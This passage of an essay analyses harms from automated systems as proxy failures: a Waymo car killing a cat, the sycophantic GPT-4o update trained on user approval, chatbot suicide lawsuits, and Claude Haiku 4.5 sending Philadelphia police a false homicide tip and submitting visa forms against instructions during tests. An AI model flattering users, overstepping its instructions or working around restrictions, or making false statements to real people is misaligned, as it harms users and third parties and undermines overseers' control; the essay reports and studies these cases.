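Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop on 16th Street. Waymo said the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", in a statement quoted by Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site. Surveillance video from the shop later showed that the cat was under the car before the car moved.

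According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a woman called Meg Brigman saw the cat walk under the front of the taxi as it waited for passengers. She hurried over, crouched down and tried to lure the cat out, but it retreated towards the back of the car. SFist (2025) reports that she was crouching there seconds before the car pulled away. Anyone watching from the pavement would have known that the car should wait.

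The car probably had no information that the cat was underneath it. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, told Mission Local that the car had almost certainly detected the cat in front of it but could not detect it underneath. She said such cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. This is an outsider's inference, since Waymo has not published what the car recorded. If she is right, the car treated the absence of a detected obstacle as a proxy for a clear path, and it either never registered that the cat was there or lost that information when the cat disappeared from view.

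In that case, either sensors under the car or a rule that the car should not move until anything that goes underneath has come out again might have been enough. Neither requires a concept of an animal's suffering.

But a taxi that followed this rule would also wait for a plastic bag. To wait for the cat but not the bag, the car would have to distinguish things it can hurt from things it can't. An engineer could do this with a list of categories and a penalty for each, which is a crude way to count harm against an action. The list would have to include animals, and might need separate categories for cats and beetles.

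Caring about the outcome also affects what an agent tries to find out. Cummings points out that a human driver could see a cat go under a car, understand that it was still there, and check before driving away. Checking takes time, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks that killing the cat would be bad. A system with a negatively valenced representation of death would have a similar reason to look again, ask the passengers, or notice a stranger kneeling by its bumper. The better-sensing explanation doesn't entirely replace the functional one, because the weight a designer gives to harm affects how much sensing is worthwhile.

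Mission Local estimates that human drivers also hit animals, probably more than a million a year on US roads, and Cummings says that they kill pets "all the time". The death of one cat, KitKat, therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous to animals than human drivers are. Waymo's injury statistics can't settle the comparison, because they cover only harm to people and don't count KitKat's death. Even if the cars are as safe for people as those statistics suggest, a developer who relied on the statistics would get no warning of a danger to animals.

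In the statement Mission Local quotes, Waymo offered sympathy and promised a donation to an animal rights organisation but did not mention any change to its cars.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter its users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about users' mental health. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

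The proxy was immediate approval. ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had added these ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI said the thumbs-up signals had too much influence. The company also said the new signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how a small addition can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the candid reply wins. If the ratings make up a fifth of the total, the scores are

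*candid: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54*

*flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58*

and training now favours flattery. Nobody has to intend this. A user who is angry with a friend may well prefer a reply that agrees with them, and they give their rating long before they find out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI itself said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

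GPT-4o probably had some information about what its users were feeling. In the open models that Tagliabue and colleagues studied, the fear and negative-emotion directions responded to users' distress, and GPT-4o was more capable than most of those models. But outsiders can't inspect its activations, so this is a guess. If it is correct, the model could detect distress but gave it too little weight, because training rewarded it for pleasing the distressed person. This would fit the functional view fairly well.

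But OpenAI's own tests could also have caught the problem. None of the tests that determined whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later said that it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised to change training and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. These are better proxies and better oversight, and they don't require the model to represent suffering.

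Lawsuits over users' suicides involve much more serious harm, but their central claims are allegations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that the conversations continued. In its response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

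By then, families and users had filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits brought by families, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old. These settlements do not establish what the chatbots caused.

Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so withdrawing it could not have fixed whatever went wrong in his conversations. If the allegation about the flagged messages is true, one part of OpenAI's system detected the danger, but this detection had too little effect on the rest of the system. That failure would resemble the one in chatbots that recognised harmful requests and still complied. The information would have been decodable but not used to stop the conversation, so a better detector alone would not have helped. A simple rule might have helped, such as passing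 a conversation to a human after a certain number of flags.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short conversations than in long ones, where the effects of safety training can weaken. This is a failure under distribution shift, and users in a lasting crisis are especially likely to have long conversations. In October 2025, the company reported that changes made with the help of mental health clinicians had roughly halved unsatisfactory answers about self-harm compared with GPT-4o. The clinicians' judgments presumably gave the model a better target than users' approval had. The result doesn't show whether the model now gives more weight to the user's suffering or has only learned what clinicians want it to write.

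### The false murder tip

The most recent of these cases occurred in July 2026, during an automated test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, visit randomly selected webpages, make up example tasks and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which had a form for witnesses. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

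Nobody was hurt, as far as anyone knows. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) cites a police statement that the site had marked the message as spam and it never went forward for investigation. But a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time, raised a family's hopes or put an innocent person under suspicion. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) responds by crediting a spam filter in Philadelphia, not anything Anthropic had built.

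The proxy was a list of forbidden actions. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred Claude from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and submitting "anything destructive". The list did not rule out submitting forms. A false witness statement doesn't destroy anything in the ordinary sense, so a model could follow every item on the list and still submit one.

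Of the five cases, this one looks the most favourable to the functional view, because concern for the people involved could have filled the gap in the list. Language models have plenty of information about how a false lead can affect a murder investigation. If someone had asked Claude beforehand whether inventing a witness could hurt a victim's family, it would very probably have said yes. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models often leave emotions out unless a question asks about them, and Claude may have done the same here.

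Anthropic, however, thinks that Claude was only producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it adds that its view may change. The words "someone matching the description" support this explanation, because the page contained no description of the killer. They read like a stock phrase that Claude included because witness forms usually contain something similar. If Claude took the form for an exercise, it misjudged the situation, much as the Cruise car did. It could have cared a great deal about grieving families and still sent the tip, because it would not have expected anyone to read it.

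Other tests suggest that Claude sometimes misjudges what a button will do. Anthropic had told it to fill in forms on a government site and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them because it expected another page asking for confirmation. According to Novaknown, the agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic attributes most of the other incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Persistence doesn't explain the tip well, because Claude had no restriction to work around.

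Several simpler measures would have prevented the tip. Anthropic could have forbidden the model from submitting forms, or used offline copies of websites. Teaching the model never to make false statements to real people might also have worked, and such honesty doesn't require a representation of suffering. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that, in testing, blocked all the incidents described. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring, and is changing how it trains its models. It accepts that, at least in the short term, training models to have good values is not enough on its own.

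Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude had sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and the police called the delay unacceptable. Factory engineers can correct a force limit soon after a robot bruises someone, but an agent that visits random websites can harm people who don't know an AI was involved, so its developers may learn of a gap in their rules much later or never.

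### Sorting the failures by cause

A better target, a better sensor or an additional rule might have prevented the harm in each of these cases. But such fixes are easy to name in hindsight, and in most of the cases they came only after something had gone wrong. A defender of the functional view could argue that one general concern for suffering and death would have covered gaps that otherwise each need a separate patch. But that concern would have helped the two cars only if they had also kept track of what might be underneath them, and Claude only if Claude had realised that the form was real.

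The evidence about causes is stronger for some failures than for others. Researchers could test the health software and the knee grade on data from thousands of patients, and engineers had the Cruise car's records. The causes given for the Waymo, ChatGPT and Claude failures depend more on inference, so the table marks them as probable. The knee study has its own row because its proxy and remedy differ from the health software's.

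| Cause | Case | Proxy | Repair or response | Simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the information but gave it no weight of its own | Health-risk software | Cost of care | Predicting illness as well as cost | The repair was itself a better proxy |
| Had the information but gave it too little weight (probable) | ChatGPT update | Users' immediate approval | Withdrawal, then changes to training and testing | A test for sycophancy before release |
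| Discarded information that was in the image | Knee X-ray grade | A fixed scale of visible damage | Training a network on reported pain, so far only in research | The network's target was itself a better proxy |
| Could not detect the victim, or lost track of it (probable) | Waymo and the cat | No obstacle detected | A donation, with no technical change mentioned | Sensors under the car, or a memory for hidden objects |
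| Misjudged the situation | Cruise and the pedestrian | Type of collision | Staying still after more kinds of crash | The same rule, adopted earlier |
| Misjudged the situation (probable) | Claude's false tip | A list of forbidden actions | Blocking tools and no live internet in internal evaluations | A ban on submitting forms |
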